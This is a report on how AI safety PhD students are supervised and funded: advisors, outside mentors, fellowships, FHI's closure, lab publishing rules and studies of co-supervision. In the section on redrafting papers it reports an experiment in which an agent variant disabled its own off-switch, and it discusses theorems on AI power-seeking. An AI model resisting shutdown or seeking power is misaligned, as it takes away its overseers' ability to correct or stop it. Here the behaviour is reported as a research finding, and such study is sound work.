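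A funder could address Kidd's concern while preserving the freedom Tsvi wanted. Without restricting the choice of problem, it could ask each student who had read their work that year and how often the two had met. Answering would take a few minutes, and the funder could easily spot students who had nobody to name.

### An anonymous grant

Funders also answer to their donors, which can conflict with a student's privacy. In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund awarded up to $40,000 to a PhD student it did not name. The student's low university pay was interfering with their research. They could not afford a new laptop, for example, and the fund thought money worries were also raising the risk of burnout. The student had a strong record in technical AI research, wanted to work on safety in the long term, and would return part of the grant if other applications succeeded.

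The student strongly preferred not to have a personalised public report. The fund did not explain the student's preference, but complaining publicly about low pay could be awkward for anyone who still needed the university's approval to graduate. Other people had told the fund that its detailed reports might put them off applying. It usually let recipients see their reports before publication, and could refer some applicants to private donors who published nothing. This was the first anonymous grant it had made itself.

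Adam Gleave, then one of the fund's managers, wrote in the report that anonymous grants "make accountability to donors harder". All the managers had approved the grant and none had a conflict of interest, but donors had to trust them on both points. The fund therefore asked Rohin Shah, who had no affiliation with it, to review the grant. Shah considered it clearly good enough to fund. His main concern was that the student might not work on safety after graduating, which he thought a relatively minor risk. The fund then asked readers whether it should make more anonymous grants and what other checks it should add.

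Shah's review was a sensible check on the decision to award the money. He had ties to the people involved, since he had been a PhD student at Berkeley, where Gleave was still one, but in a field this small few qualified reviewers have no such ties. The review could not help donors find out what happened after the award. The public can look up Mindermann's papers or learn that Ngo left his PhD, but cannot tell whether the anonymous student finished, whether they stayed in safety, or how much of the money they returned.

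An outside funder can also help a student when the university falls short. With this grant, the fund could pay for a laptop and relieve some of the financial pressure. Its published reasoning does not mention the student's advisor or any outside mentor, so readers cannot tell whether the student had good supervision.

### Disputes and suspected misconduct

Falling out with the person who guides the research is less risky for a student when that person is an outside mentor. The student can usually stop working with the mentor, who cannot fail the thesis. The student loses guidance and perhaps a reference, which may matter a lot in a small field, but falling out with an ordinary advisor may put their funding, guidance and degree at risk all at once.

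Students with an outside mentor have a harder time getting a dispute settled, because the university has no authority over a researcher at a nonprofit and a nominal advisor will know little about the project beyond what the student tells them. Mentoring programmes partly fill this gap. In *Summer Fellowship 2025*, the Centre for the Governance of AI gives fellows supervisors and a research manager, who helps them decide which project and what kind of output would be most valuable. MATS also employs research managers, so its fellows have somebody else to talk to if a mentor loses interest or pushes an unsuitable project. But a MATS fellow who wants an extension still needs the mentor's endorsement, which is a strong reason to keep quiet about problems. A student with an informal mentor has no research manager to approach.

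The advisor and the mentor may also disagree. If the mentor thinks a project has become pointless for AI safety and the advisor thinks it needs only one more chapter, the advisor's opinion counts for the degree. The student may reasonably follow the advisor until graduation even if the mentor is right.

Suspected misconduct is more serious. Guo, Turner and the students on the 2021 panel describe no such case, so this account is inferred from how the institutions normally work. Universities investigate allegations against their own students and staff. If a mentor notices that a student's graph leaves out the runs in which the method failed, the mentor can ask for the complete results, refuse to continue and report the matter to the university. An advisor from another part of machine learning could spot the same problem, but only by looking at the experiments. A funder that receives a one-page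 report each year would almost certainly learn of it from someone else.

If the student suspects the mentor of misconduct, the complaint has to go to the mentor's employer. At a small nonprofit, the person who receives it may be the mentor's close colleague. At an AI lab, the relevant data may be confidential. The university can still reject a chapter based on results it cannot trust, which protects the integrity of the degree but leaves the student to replace the chapter. An engaged advisor could help by asking early who holds the data and whether the thesis examiners will be able to see it.

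### When the advisor leaves or the money ends

Any PhD student can lose their advisor to another university or a company. A student paid from the advisor's grant may lose their income too. A student with a safety fellowship keeps the funding, at least at first, and can bring it to a potential new advisor.

The student still has to find an advisor. A Buterin fellow who could only find a professor willing to supervise a different subject could finish the degree but would lose the fellowship.

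A nominal advisor's departure may barely affect the research, since the outside mentor was guiding it, but the handover may go badly. A nominal advisor can pass on little more than the forms, whereas an engaged one could tell a successor which results are solid and what remains to be done. The new advisor has to rely on the student or the outside mentor for that information.

Funding can also run out under any kind of supervision. A professor whose grant is ending knows the group's students need money and has a reason to look for more. Parenthetically Speaking warns that the professor may have made no such plans for a student on a fellowship. FLI allows extensions at its own discretion. The outside mentor may know a suitable funder or write a strong reference, but rarely has a budget to fund the student's PhD.

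Most of these problems are familiar from ordinary PhDs, and dividing the job changes them in different ways:

| Event | Under ordinary supervision | What the division changes |
|---|---|---|
| The project stalls | An inattentive advisor may miss it | Each party can assume that another is checking |
| Student and guide fall out | The student may lose guidance, income and degree | The degree is safer, but nobody has authority over both sides |
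| Someone suspects misconduct | One university can usually investigate | People and data may belong to different organisations |
| The advisor leaves | The student needs a new advisor and perhaps new funding | The money can stay, but the funder may have to accept the new advisor's promise |
| Funding ends | The advisor often knows in advance and looks for more | The advisor may have no money ready |

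Guo's ten weeks of drifting belong partly in each column, since he had outside funding but no outside mentor.

### The Future of Humanity Institute closes

An outside mentor's institution can also close. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes how this happened at Oxford. Anders Sandberg had worked at the institute since 2006, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

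FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of the money remained unspent, which Sandberg blames on the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and on its later hiring freezes. From 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring. Lead researchers and many junior ones left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

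Sandberg calls these years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", though he admits that FHI put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* also links the closure to the controversy over an offensive email that the director, Nick Bostrom, wrote in the 1990s.

FHI's doctoral scholars came from nearly every academic division at Oxford, in subjects including law, engineering, computer science and zoology. The first were due to start in autumn 2019, so those who studied full-time and finished in three or four years would have left before FHI closed in April 2024. Later and part-time students were more likely to still be studying when it closed. Open Philanthropy funded more doctoral places in February 2020 (*Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*, 2020), and a student who started on one of these that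 autumn could easily have still been writing a thesis at the closure.

There is no known public record of what happened to the scholars' funding, offices or supervision. Sandberg does not discuss it in his account of the final years. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that, on the day of the closure, FHI replaced its website with a simple page and a four-paragraph statement. In it, FHI explained that staff contracts would not be renewed but did not mention the students. The scholars may have been well looked after, since a university can make such arrangements without announcing them.

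The scholarship's terms suggest that students' supervision and places on their degrees were safest. The University of Oxford had admitted the scholars through its ordinary departments, so a student supervised by a computer science professor would still have had both. It is unclear who took over the payments FHI had promised. Students would have needed a new arrangement for their desks, and they had already lost many of the researchers they might have talked to over lunch.

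Even in better years, an FHI mentor might not have stayed for a student's whole doctorate. Sandberg recalls that FHI hired researchers for two or three years and offered perhaps 30 percent of them an extension. He thought this let FHI take chances on unusual people, since the university made it practically impossible to fire anyone. A researcher who had helped a student choose a thesis topic would quite probably be gone by the time the thesis was finished.

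Mindermann's PhD shows how a university supervisor can provide continuity. In 2021, about halfway through the PhD, Allan Dafoe's governance programme left Oxford to become an independent organisation. Mindermann still had Yarin Gal, his official supervisor in computer science, and finished in 2023. It is unclear how much Dafoe continued to advise him after that.

### The Buterin pledge

A funder can also complicate a student's relationship with their mentors. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) requires its Buterin PhD and postdoctoral fellows to pledge half of their gross monthly pay to charity if they join certain AI companies within two years of completing the fellowship. The pledge also covers half of any bonus or stock options, and both the fellow and FLI must accept the charity.

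The pledge covers companies racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence without pushing for strong, binding AI regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. FLI believes that moving from the fellowship to one of these companies, "even on a safety team", does humanity more harm than good. It also wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A researcher who hopes for a highly paid job at a company may hesitate to criticise it.

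The pledge is in the terms for the 2026 class but was not in the autumn 2023 call. Unless FLI applied it to existing fellows, it covers at most the five PhD students in the classes of 2025 and 2026. A student who started in 2026 and finished in five years would still be subject to it until 2033.

As a rough example, a graduate who earns $300,000 at one of these companies and pays 30 percent of their taxable income in tax would normally keep $210,000. Under the pledge, they would give away $150,000. If the whole donation were tax-deductible, they would keep $105,000, the same as from a $150,000 job elsewhere. With no deduction, they would keep $60,000. Stock options could be harder to handle because an employee may be unable to sell or transfer them.

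If the student's main mentor works at Anthropic, the two can still meet and write a paper together under the pledge, and the mentor can still recommend the student to a university or nonprofit. But the pledge makes the most obvious next step, a job at Anthropic, much less attractive. Anthropic hires many of its own fellows, and GovAI lists DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its alumni's employers. A mentor who is partly looking for future colleagues may prefer to work with a student who is freer to accept an offer.

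FLI counts the two years from the end of the fellowship, so a summer internship in the third year of a PhD seems to fall outside the pledge, though a student would be wise to ask. FLI does not say whether someone who leaves the PhD for a lab job, as Ngo did, has "completed" the fellowship, or how long the monthly donations must continue. Its published terms set no penalty for breaking the pledge, and by then FLI would have no stipend left to withhold, so it might have to rely on the graduate's word.

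Whether the pledge is a good idea depends largely on whether safety researchers do more good inside these companies or outside them. People who think the companies need more safety staff will see it as an obstacle to useful work. FLI thinks it does harm when researchers join these companies, so it intends the pledge partly to discourage them from joining.

The pledge does less to address conflicts of interest during the PhD. A student who relies on a company for a mentor and thousands of dollars of computing each month already has a reason not to offend it, even if they never intend to work there. A university advisor with no connection to the company is well placed to ask whether that reliance has affected the research, but has to know the research well enough to tell.

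## Papers, authorship and help with publishing

An advisor can often help a student publish a safety paper even if they know too little about the project to judge its importance, because reviewers at machine learning conferences judge safety papers much as they judge any others.

### Getting a paper through review

Researchers usually submit a machine learning paper to a conference by a fixed date, within its page limit and with their names removed. A few reviewers score the paper and list objections. The authors get a short time to reply, and then a more senior reviewer weighs both sides in a "meta-review" and recommends a decision. Researchers often revise a rejected paper and try another conference a few months later. Students can read examples of these exchanges, such as the reviews, reply and meta-review that NeurIPS published for *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner,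 Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020).

An experienced advisor first helps a student choose where to submit. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tested attainable utility preservation, the penalty on side effects that Turner later stopped working on. They posted the paper online in February and presented it in August at an AI safety workshop held alongside a large AI conference in Macao. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, and people at this one already thought safety was worth studying. Turner's later paper on power-seeking went online in December 2019 but didn't appear at NeurIPS until 2021.

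An advisor can also help present the work to reviewers who don't share the student's worries. Turner and colleagues open *Conservative Agency* with a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its reward badly. A reviewer can take that problem seriously without believing in superintelligent AI. The introduction to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is bolder and includes Marvin Minsky's imagined AI that turns the planet into computers to prove a theorem, but Turner and colleagues make no claim about when AI systems might plausibly seek power on a large scale.

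Redrafting often means adding experiments as well as rewriting sentences. Reviewers expect a new method to beat existing ones, and they want to know which of its parts matter. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested seven kinds of agent on five small grid-world tasks, and only the full version of their method passed all five. One variant, which was penalised for losing abilities but not for gaining them, disabled its own off-switch because staying on did not reduce its ability to do anything. An advisor who specialises in planning can suggest testing such variants without having a view on AI risk. The advisor can also tell the student which of the reviewers' objections need a new experiment and which need only clearer wording.

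A fellowship's research fund, such as FLI's $10,000, can pay for computing and conference travel, but it would cover little of the cost of large experiments. Anthropic's fellows get more than that for computing every month, and MATS fellows were to get $12,000 for twelve weeks in the summer of 2026, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*.

Money can also buy some help with the writing. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) thank a proofreader, and Turner hired a professional to help with his dissertation. FLI says its fund is for research-related expenses, so a student might be able to use it for proofreading. But choosing a venue, anticipating reviewers' objections and answering them require someone who knows both the conference and the paper. A student can't buy a reference either. An advisor who helped with a paper can describe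 what the student did when the first experiment failed, while one who only saw the finished version can say little that isn't already on the student's CV.

### What author lists show

On machine learning papers, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior person who supervised it. Author lists are therefore some of the best public evidence of who helped a student.

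Turner's university advisor, Prasad Tadepalli, is the last author on all four Turner papers discussed here. Filan (2021) introduced Turner as Tadepalli's student in an interview about *Conservative Agency*, by then retitled *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, and *Optimal Policies*. The table compares these papers with one by Sören Mindermann, who had a top-up grant, and one by Zhijing Jin, who had a Buterin fellowship.

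| Paper | Student | University advisors among the authors | Authors from outside the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conservative Agency* | Turner | Tadepalli | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Berkeley) |
| *Avoiding Side Effects* | Turner | Tadepalli | None |
| *Optimal Policies* | Turner | Tadepalli | Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch (Berkeley), Logan Smith (Mississippi State) |
| *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* | Turner | Tadepalli | None |
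| The alignment problem | Mindermann | None | Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan |
| When language models should allow exceptions to moral rules | Jin | Bernhard Schölkopf, Mrinmaya Sachan, Rada Mihalcea | Sydney Levine and others |

Turner's outside co-authors changed between papers. Hadfield-Menell, who had co-supervised his summer at CHAI, is on the first paper but none of the other three. Tadepalli is on all four, which fits Turner's description of an engaged advisor. Neale Ratzlaff, also of Oregon State, co-authored the second paper, *Avoiding Side Effects*, in 2020. Turner and colleagues had thanked Ratzlaff a year earlier for helping to prepare *Conservative Agency*.

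Mindermann's alignment paper has no university advisor among its authors. His official supervisor, Yarin Gal, worked mainly on how machine learning models handle uncertainty. Gal did co-author Mindermann's *Science* paper on COVID-19 restrictions. Counting joint papers could miss any help Gal gave with AI safety, since an advisor can discuss a paper every week without becoming an author.

Jin's paper, which FLI lists among its fellows' results, is about whether language models can predict when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. Jin's three supervisors worked in fields other than AI safety. Schölkopf was best known for work on causation, and Sachan and Mihalcea for work on language processing. But the question drew on language processing and psychology, and the authors included experts in both, among them Levine, who studies the psychology of moral judgment. A student whose safety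 question overlaps with the advisor's field like this may not need much outside help.

Authorship is good evidence that somebody contributed to a paper and was willing to be publicly associated with it, but much weaker evidence that they mentored the student. Co-authors may be fellow students or may have helped with only one proof, and some research groups add the head of the lab to nearly every paper. An author list doesn't show who proposed the question or who would have told the student to drop it. Projects that never became papers have no author lists, so students with the worst guidance may be missing from this evidence.

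Acknowledgements record some of the help that author lists leave out. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues compared their method with one by Victoria Krakovna and others, and they thank Krakovna for feedback. She was well placed to notice if they had tested her method unfairly. They also thank Thomas Dietterich and Alan Fern, who were professors at Turner's university. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers*, Turner and Tadepalli thank only two named readers besides the anonymous reviewers and the proofreader, far fewer than in *Optimal Policies*. Whom authors thank varies from person to person and from paper to paper, so these counts are weak evidence of how much help they had.

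The acknowledgements are more reliable about funding. In *Optimal Policies*, Turner and colleagues report that Turner was funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers. The US National Science Foundation funded Tadepalli. Tadepalli therefore gained a publication by working with a student whose funding came from other sources.

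### Papers or forum posts

Published papers are the safest material for a thesis. Turner reused his papers as dissertation chapters and cited a sequence of blog posts as a supplement. A student who spends two years writing excellent posts may have to rewrite them in a more conventional form before a committee will accept them.

Papers also reach people who don't read AI safety forums. The philosopher David Thorstad could examine Turner's argument closely because Turner had stated it as theorems with definite assumptions. Thorstad considered it alongside other power-seeking theorems, including later ones by Turner and Tadepalli. Gleave and colleagues add that the pressure to publish teaches students to write for other machine learning researchers and defend their work to them. That matters when a student's advisor and mentor already agree that the project is worthwhile, since neither is likely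 to raise the most basic objections.

Forum posts are faster to publish than conference papers, and their readers care about the question. Turner introduced attainable utility preservation in a post, so readers could criticise the idea before he spent months testing it more thoroughly. A post can also present a confusion, a failed approach or half an argument, which are hard to publish at a conference. Posting is most valuable for the open-ended work that some funders wanted.

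Forum readers can be demanding too. One compared versions of *Optimal Policies* and noticed that an earlier draft claimed a theorem showed that farsighted agents would usually acquire resources, but a later version presented this as a conjecture. The reader thought nobody should cite the paper as formal proof of a core argument about AI risk, even if a top conference accepted it. Acceptance could not settle that objection, because conference reviewers mainly check whether a paper supports its own claims, and the reader was worried about how other people would use the paper.

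A forum post is also easier to correct than a conference paper. In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum version of the work. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who hadn't understood his later criticism. The original conference paper doesn't include this warning.

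Turner grew tired of arguing on LessWrong. At the end of 2022 he moved to experimental work, partly because Critch, his co-author on *Optimal Policies*, had persuaded him that arguing online was not very productive. As Turner remembered it, Critch's advice was that if you want people to adopt your ideas, you should do something they can't do and then explain how you did it.

Students can sometimes present the same work in both a forum post and a paper. In the forum post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner explained the intuitions behind his method and sent readers to *Conservative Agency* for the full experiments. Doing both takes more time, but the two formats suit different stages. For an experimental project, a student can write the paper first and then summarise it in a post. For a conceptual one, it makes more sense to post early, find out whether the question survives criticism,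 and write a paper if it does. The advisor needs to know about this plan, because months of posting may otherwise look like a lack of progress.

Outside mentors have also become more interested in papers. In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS advertises its fellows' record of more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. In its first call for fellows, Anthropic aimed for each fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper, and it later reported that over 80% of fellows in earlier groups had produced papers. A student on one of these programmes is now less likely to have a mentor who thinks conference papers are a distraction, but the mentor is more likely to want a paper on a topic unrelated to the thesis.

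### Publishing with someone at an AI lab

A mentor at an AI lab may need the employer's permission to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The changes reportedly made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

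The review applies to DeepMind's researchers, but a student can't easily publish a joint paper while a co-author waits for approval. A six-month wait could make the student miss a conference deadline or submit a thesis with one fewer publication. Safety projects are especially likely to run into such a rule, because their purpose is often to find weaknesses in AI products. A student should therefore ask about review before starting, while they can still choose a different model to test.

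The lab fellowships avoid much of the problem by keeping fellows away from confidential systems. Anthropic's first fellows were not officially employees, and all their projects were to use public services and open-source models. In its call for the groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic relaxed this to "primarily" using outside infrastructure, but still wanted a public output. OpenAI's fellows also work without internal access, but get credits to use its models. These limits make the results easier to include in a thesis, which is normally public, and easier for other researchers to repeat.

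Neither company explains in its public calls who owns the code a fellow writes or whether the company must approve a paper. A student would have to check the contract and compare it with the university's rules. Under MIT's *13.1 Intellectual Property*, graduate students must sign an intellectual property agreement, and MIT treats money donated to it for a particular researcher as its own. MIT generally owns intellectual property created with its funding or as part of its research projects. A student whose fellowship is paid through MIT may therefore still be subject to its ownership rules, even without relying on the advisor's grants.

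MIT warns in its *Guiding Principles Regarding Student Intellectual Property Rights* (2024) that ownership always depends on the facts of the case. MIT counts software as intellectual property, so questions of ownership can arise even if nobody plans to patent anything. If both the lab and the university could claim the same code, the student should get them to agree on who owns it before writing it. The student also needs MIT's prior approval for thesis work. They should record which parts of a joint project are theirs, because an examiner will want to know what each person did even if two fellows share first authorship of the paper.

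MIT also makes the faculty supervisor the steward of research data, responsible for ensuring that students manage and store it properly. This is awkward for a nominal advisor whose student keeps all the results in an outside lab's account. The student can make it easier by copying the code, data and experiment records to the university throughout the project, if the contract allows it.

Access to a lab's money and mentors often ends before peer review does. Suppose an OpenAI fellow finishes on 5 February 2027 and submits a paper in May, and the reviewers ask for another experiment in July. The fellowship's computing support will have ended five months earlier, and the mentor may be busy with somebody else. An extension can help. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, its extension usually begins about two weeks after the main programme and lasts long enough to cover a round of reviews. Without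 an extension, the student could use a fellowship's research fund to rerun the experiment, as long as the company still offers the same model.

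## What studies of other jointly supervised PhDs found

Nobody appears to have compared AI safety students who had nominal advisors with similar students who had closely involved ones. Such a study would be hard because Open Philanthropy and FLI together named just over fifty PhD fellows, many of whom had advisors who knew their subject well. The nearest evidence comes from studies of PhD students in other fields who had a second supervisor, worked with an outside organisation, moved away from their advisor's topic or brought their own funding.

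### How much time ordinary supervisors give

In 2025 the journal *Nature* surveyed 3,785 doctoral students around the world, and about half said they spent less than an hour a week with their supervisor (Nature, 2025, *What makes PhD students happy?*). The share was 61 percent in Britain and 60 percent in Germany. About half of ordinary students therefore get less time with a supervisor than the hour a week that MATS tells its fellows to expect from a mentor, although MATS promises that hour only for the length of a programme.

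Around 82 percent of students who met with their supervisors for at least an hour a week were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, compared with 69 percent of the others. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) reports a smaller gap for the 568 respondents in the United States, 81 percent against 72 percent. The US respondents who met for at least an hour a week were also more likely to say their PhD had matched their expectations (65 percent against 49 percent). About a quarter of all respondents named inadequate mentoring as one of their main concerns.

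Students whose experiments are working may find it easier to go and see their supervisor, so the survey can't establish that an extra half-hour a week with a supervisor would make students happier. The pattern also doesn't hold between countries. In India 60 percent of students had at least an hour a week and in Britain only 39 percent did, yet 76 percent were satisfied in both. Advance HE, a British higher education charity, found a higher figure for Britain in its own 2025 survey, with 83 percent of research students satisfied.

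When Nature asked students what advice they would give someone considering a PhD, 20 percent of the answers were about choosing a good supervisor or mentor and 13 percent were about choosing the right topic. The 2021 panellists had also ranked the supervisor above the topic. But most of Nature's respondents presumably had a supervisor who knew their topic, so few of them would have had to choose between a good supervisor and the right topic.

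### PhDs shared with a company or institute

An industrial PhD looks more like the divided arrangement, because the student works towards a university degree on a project that also involves an outside organisation. *Does working with industry come at a price?* (Salimi, Bekkers and Frenken, 2015) compared collaborative and ordinary projects among 448 PhDs at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. The collaborative projects led to more patents and more academic publications, and to more citations of both, so working with an outsider did not seem to harm the students academically.

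But the advantage came specifically from projects with Philips, the electronics company founded in Eindhoven, and with public research organisations. When Salimi and colleagues counted only top publications, collaborative projects no longer did better than ordinary ones.

The results for public research organisations are the more encouraging ones for AI safety, since an institute like FHI resembles one of them more than it resembles a manufacturer. But Philips had worked beside the university for decades, while a nonprofit with a handful of staff may never have helped anyone through a PhD. On this evidence, an outside partner neither helps nor hurts a student's record of top publications, which matters because a machine learning student's prospects depend heavily on a few selective conferences.

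The partners may also have picked the best students or the most promising problems, in which case their projects would have done well anyway. A study of one technical university can't rule that out elsewhere, and patents are a poor measure of success in AI safety.

The biggest difference is that a company and a university that share a PhD student usually make a formal agreement in advance about who will supervise, who will pay and who may publish. A safety student who meets a researcher at a workshop and then sends them drafts has no such agreement. The Eindhoven results are therefore a reasonable guide to what a formal partnership might achieve, but a poor guide to informal mentoring.

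### More than one supervisor

Even a formal co-supervisor may do very little. Ahmed, Frykmer and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Supervision in Doctoral Studies*, interviewed co-supervisors and doctoral students at Lund University in Sweden. Some co-supervisors were only marginally involved in the project, while others contributed substantially to the research. The main supervisor typically carried more of the responsibility. The study was a group project for a course that academics take, so it can show that the role varies but not how often each version occurs.

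British supervisors also report spending less time as second supervisors than as main supervisors. According to Times Higher Education's *PhD supervision ‘undervalued’ by UK universities*, 45 percent of respondents to a large national survey spent at least three hours a week as main supervisors, plus one or two hours as second supervisors. Those are hours per supervisor, not per student. Still, an AI safety student who persuades the university to appoint a mentor as co-supervisor should agree with the mentor on how often they will meet, because the title doesn't guarantee a particular amount of time.

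In 2009, a political science department in Stockholm stopped giving each first-year doctoral student an individual supervisor. Instead, the students met regularly as a group with several experienced researchers, who commented on everybody's work. Agné and Mörkenstam (2018), in *PhD students supervised collectively rather than individually are quicker to complete their theses*, compared 145 students admitted before and after the change. Those who started under individual supervision took an average of 92 months to defend their theses, compared with 57 months for those who started in the group.

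A difference of almost three years is suspiciously large. The averages run from admission to defence, and the results came out in April 2018. Anyone admitted after the summer of 2010 who needed 92 months could not have finished by then, so the slowest of the newer students were probably missing from their average. Agné and Mörkenstam also ran statistical analyses that allowed for other influences on completion, and these still favoured the group. But other things in the department may have changed after 2009, and both men had directed the programme. They point out that they did not measure thesis quality, and that fast progress might go with superficial research.

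If the benefit is real, part of it may come from bringing the experienced researchers together. Agné and Mörkenstam mention that group supervision can resolve disagreements among senior staff and delay the choice of a single supervisor until the student has a topic. A safety student's advisor and mentor might never have met. A joint call once a term would take little time and copy this part of the Stockholm model, though nobody has tested whether it would help. The other part, learning from fellow students, is closer to what a MATS cohort provides.

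*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) found that students of early-career advisors published more and received more citations, whereas students of mid- and late-career advisors were more likely to get an academic job at a top American institution. The paper therefore suggests that universities encourage junior and senior staff to advise students together. This is an extrapolation from students who had one kind of advisor or the other. A safety student with a young mentor at a nonprofit and an eminent professor would benefit little from the professor's connections unless the professor knew the student well enough to recommend them.

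### How far to move from the advisor's topic

Most safety students with an advisor from another field had to decide how far their thesis would depart from the advisor's work. In *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024), Xing, Sun and colleagues studied more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and students in chemistry, neuroscience and physics between 1960 and 2021. They grouped each pair's papers into topics by checking which papers later authors cited together. They then calculated the share of the student's topics that the mentor had never published on. For a student who worked on two of the mentor's topics and two new ones, that share would be one half.

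Students who moved a moderate distance away from their mentor's research produced the most cited work. Those who stayed very close or went very far were cited less. The most successful scientists often began with one of the mentor's secondary interests and built their own line of research from there.

In AI safety, that might mean finding a professor who mainly works on image recognition but has written a couple of papers on fooling image classifiers, and then studying how to fool language models. This approach fits the gradual move towards safety that Gleave and colleagues recommend. A philosophical thesis on the goals of future AI systems under the same professor would be near the far end of the scale.

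The sample has a serious gap, however, because Xing and colleagues included only scientists who had published at least 20 papers. Students who picked a topic nobody around them understood, got stuck and left research are not in the data, which makes distance look safer than it is. The measure also covers whole careers. Someone who wrote a conventional thesis and branched out at 45 can have the same score as someone who broke away in the first year, but only the second person needed a mentor elsewhere during the PhD. Computer science also wasn't one of the three fields.

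Xing and colleagues also found that scientists who wrote a very large share of their papers with their mentors had less impact, while those who worked with the mentor's other collaborators had more. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) similarly found that computer scientists who kept working with their former advisors tended to have less academic success later.

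Neither result supports having a nominal advisor. A researcher who struggles to find new collaborators may keep writing papers with the old advisor, so the continued partnership could be an effect of a weak career rather than its cause. Leaving an advisor after learning from them is also very different from never having worked with them. If anything, the benefit of meeting a mentor's collaborators is a reason to want an advisor who makes introductions.

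### When the experts suddenly left

None of these comparisons can fully separate the effect of supervision from the tendency of strong students to find good supervisors. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, got around this problem by studying students who lost their professors for reasons unrelated to the students. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematicians. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while Munich and Tübingen lost none.

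Waldinger had data on all 690 students who received a mathematics PhD from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured each department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' papers from 1925 to 1932. He then compared the change in students' results in departments where quality fell with the change in departments that had lost no one. The table gives his estimate of what a student gained from a department whose quality was one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differed.

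| Outcome | Average for all students | Gain from a better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published the thesis in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their career | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Number of citations in their career | 11.2 | 6.3 |

These effects are very large and lasted for decades. Nazi policies also affected students in other ways, but those policies applied to every university, and the results were the same when Waldinger left out the Jewish students. This is the best evidence that a PhD student benefits from having leading researchers nearby. Dericks and colleagues found no such benefit for student satisfaction, but a student can be happy with a supervisor and still learn less than they would have from a better researcher.

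The German students lost a whole department's expertise, including lectures, seminars and contacts. Waldinger's figures are about the average professor in a department, so a safety student with a nominal advisor in an excellent department might still get much of the benefit, as long as other people there could help with the topic.

The German students also had no outside mentor. Waldinger explains that nearly all the dismissed professors emigrated immediately, many of them eventually to the United States, and could hardly go on supervising unofficially. Most of the few who stayed died in concentration camps or killed themselves. An AI safety student whose advisor can't help may still have a mentor in Berkeley who is happy to talk every week. We can't learn from Waldinger's study how much of an absent expert's help those calls would replace.

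His companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the same dismissals did not make the remaining professors less productive, even in departments that had lost their best people. The professors did depend on the quality of their co-authors, who could be anywhere. Waldinger's explanation is that young researchers rely on their department because they don't yet belong to a professional network outside it. A safety student who has spent a summer at CHAI and six months with MATS has the beginnings of such a network, and might need the department less than an ordinary student does. This is plausible, but the German data can't be used to check it because the students in it were not in this position.

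### Fellowships compared with assistantships

Guo's ten weeks alone at Stanford raise the worry that a student with independent money will drift away from the advisor. Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) tested this in *Training across the academy*, using 3,678 students who had applied between 1995 and 2005 for the US National Science Foundation fellowship that Chen won. Some won three years of funding. The others received an honourable mention but no money, so they mostly worked as research or teaching assistants. The researchers matched winners with similar runners-up and tracked both groups over 16 years.

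The winners were 2.5 percentage points more likely to finish the PhD and 4.3 points more likely to go on to an academic research job, mostly because more of them became postdocs. Their publication count, adjusted for the number of authors, was higher by about 11% of the average. The award made no clear difference to their chances of getting a tenure-track post.

Winning also raised the chance that a student would publish with their advisor by 4.2 percentage points. To check that winners had not just chosen friendlier professors, Graddy-Reed and colleagues looked separately at 885 students whose advisors had supervised both winners and runners-up. In this group, the difference was 7.4 points. The winners' lead in number of joint papers was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate barely changed (0.17 of a paper in both cases), so the smaller group may just have had too few students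 to be sure.

By this measure, Guo's experience was therefore not typical of fellowship holders. One possible reason is that a professor who doesn't have to raise a student's salary has more time to do research with them. But a joint paper is a rough measure of guidance, and it could miss the students this report covers. Most National Science Foundation fellows presumably worked on something their advisor also cared about, so the advisor had good reason to join in. A professor of computer systems has less reason to join a student's work on AI alignment, regardless of who pays the student.

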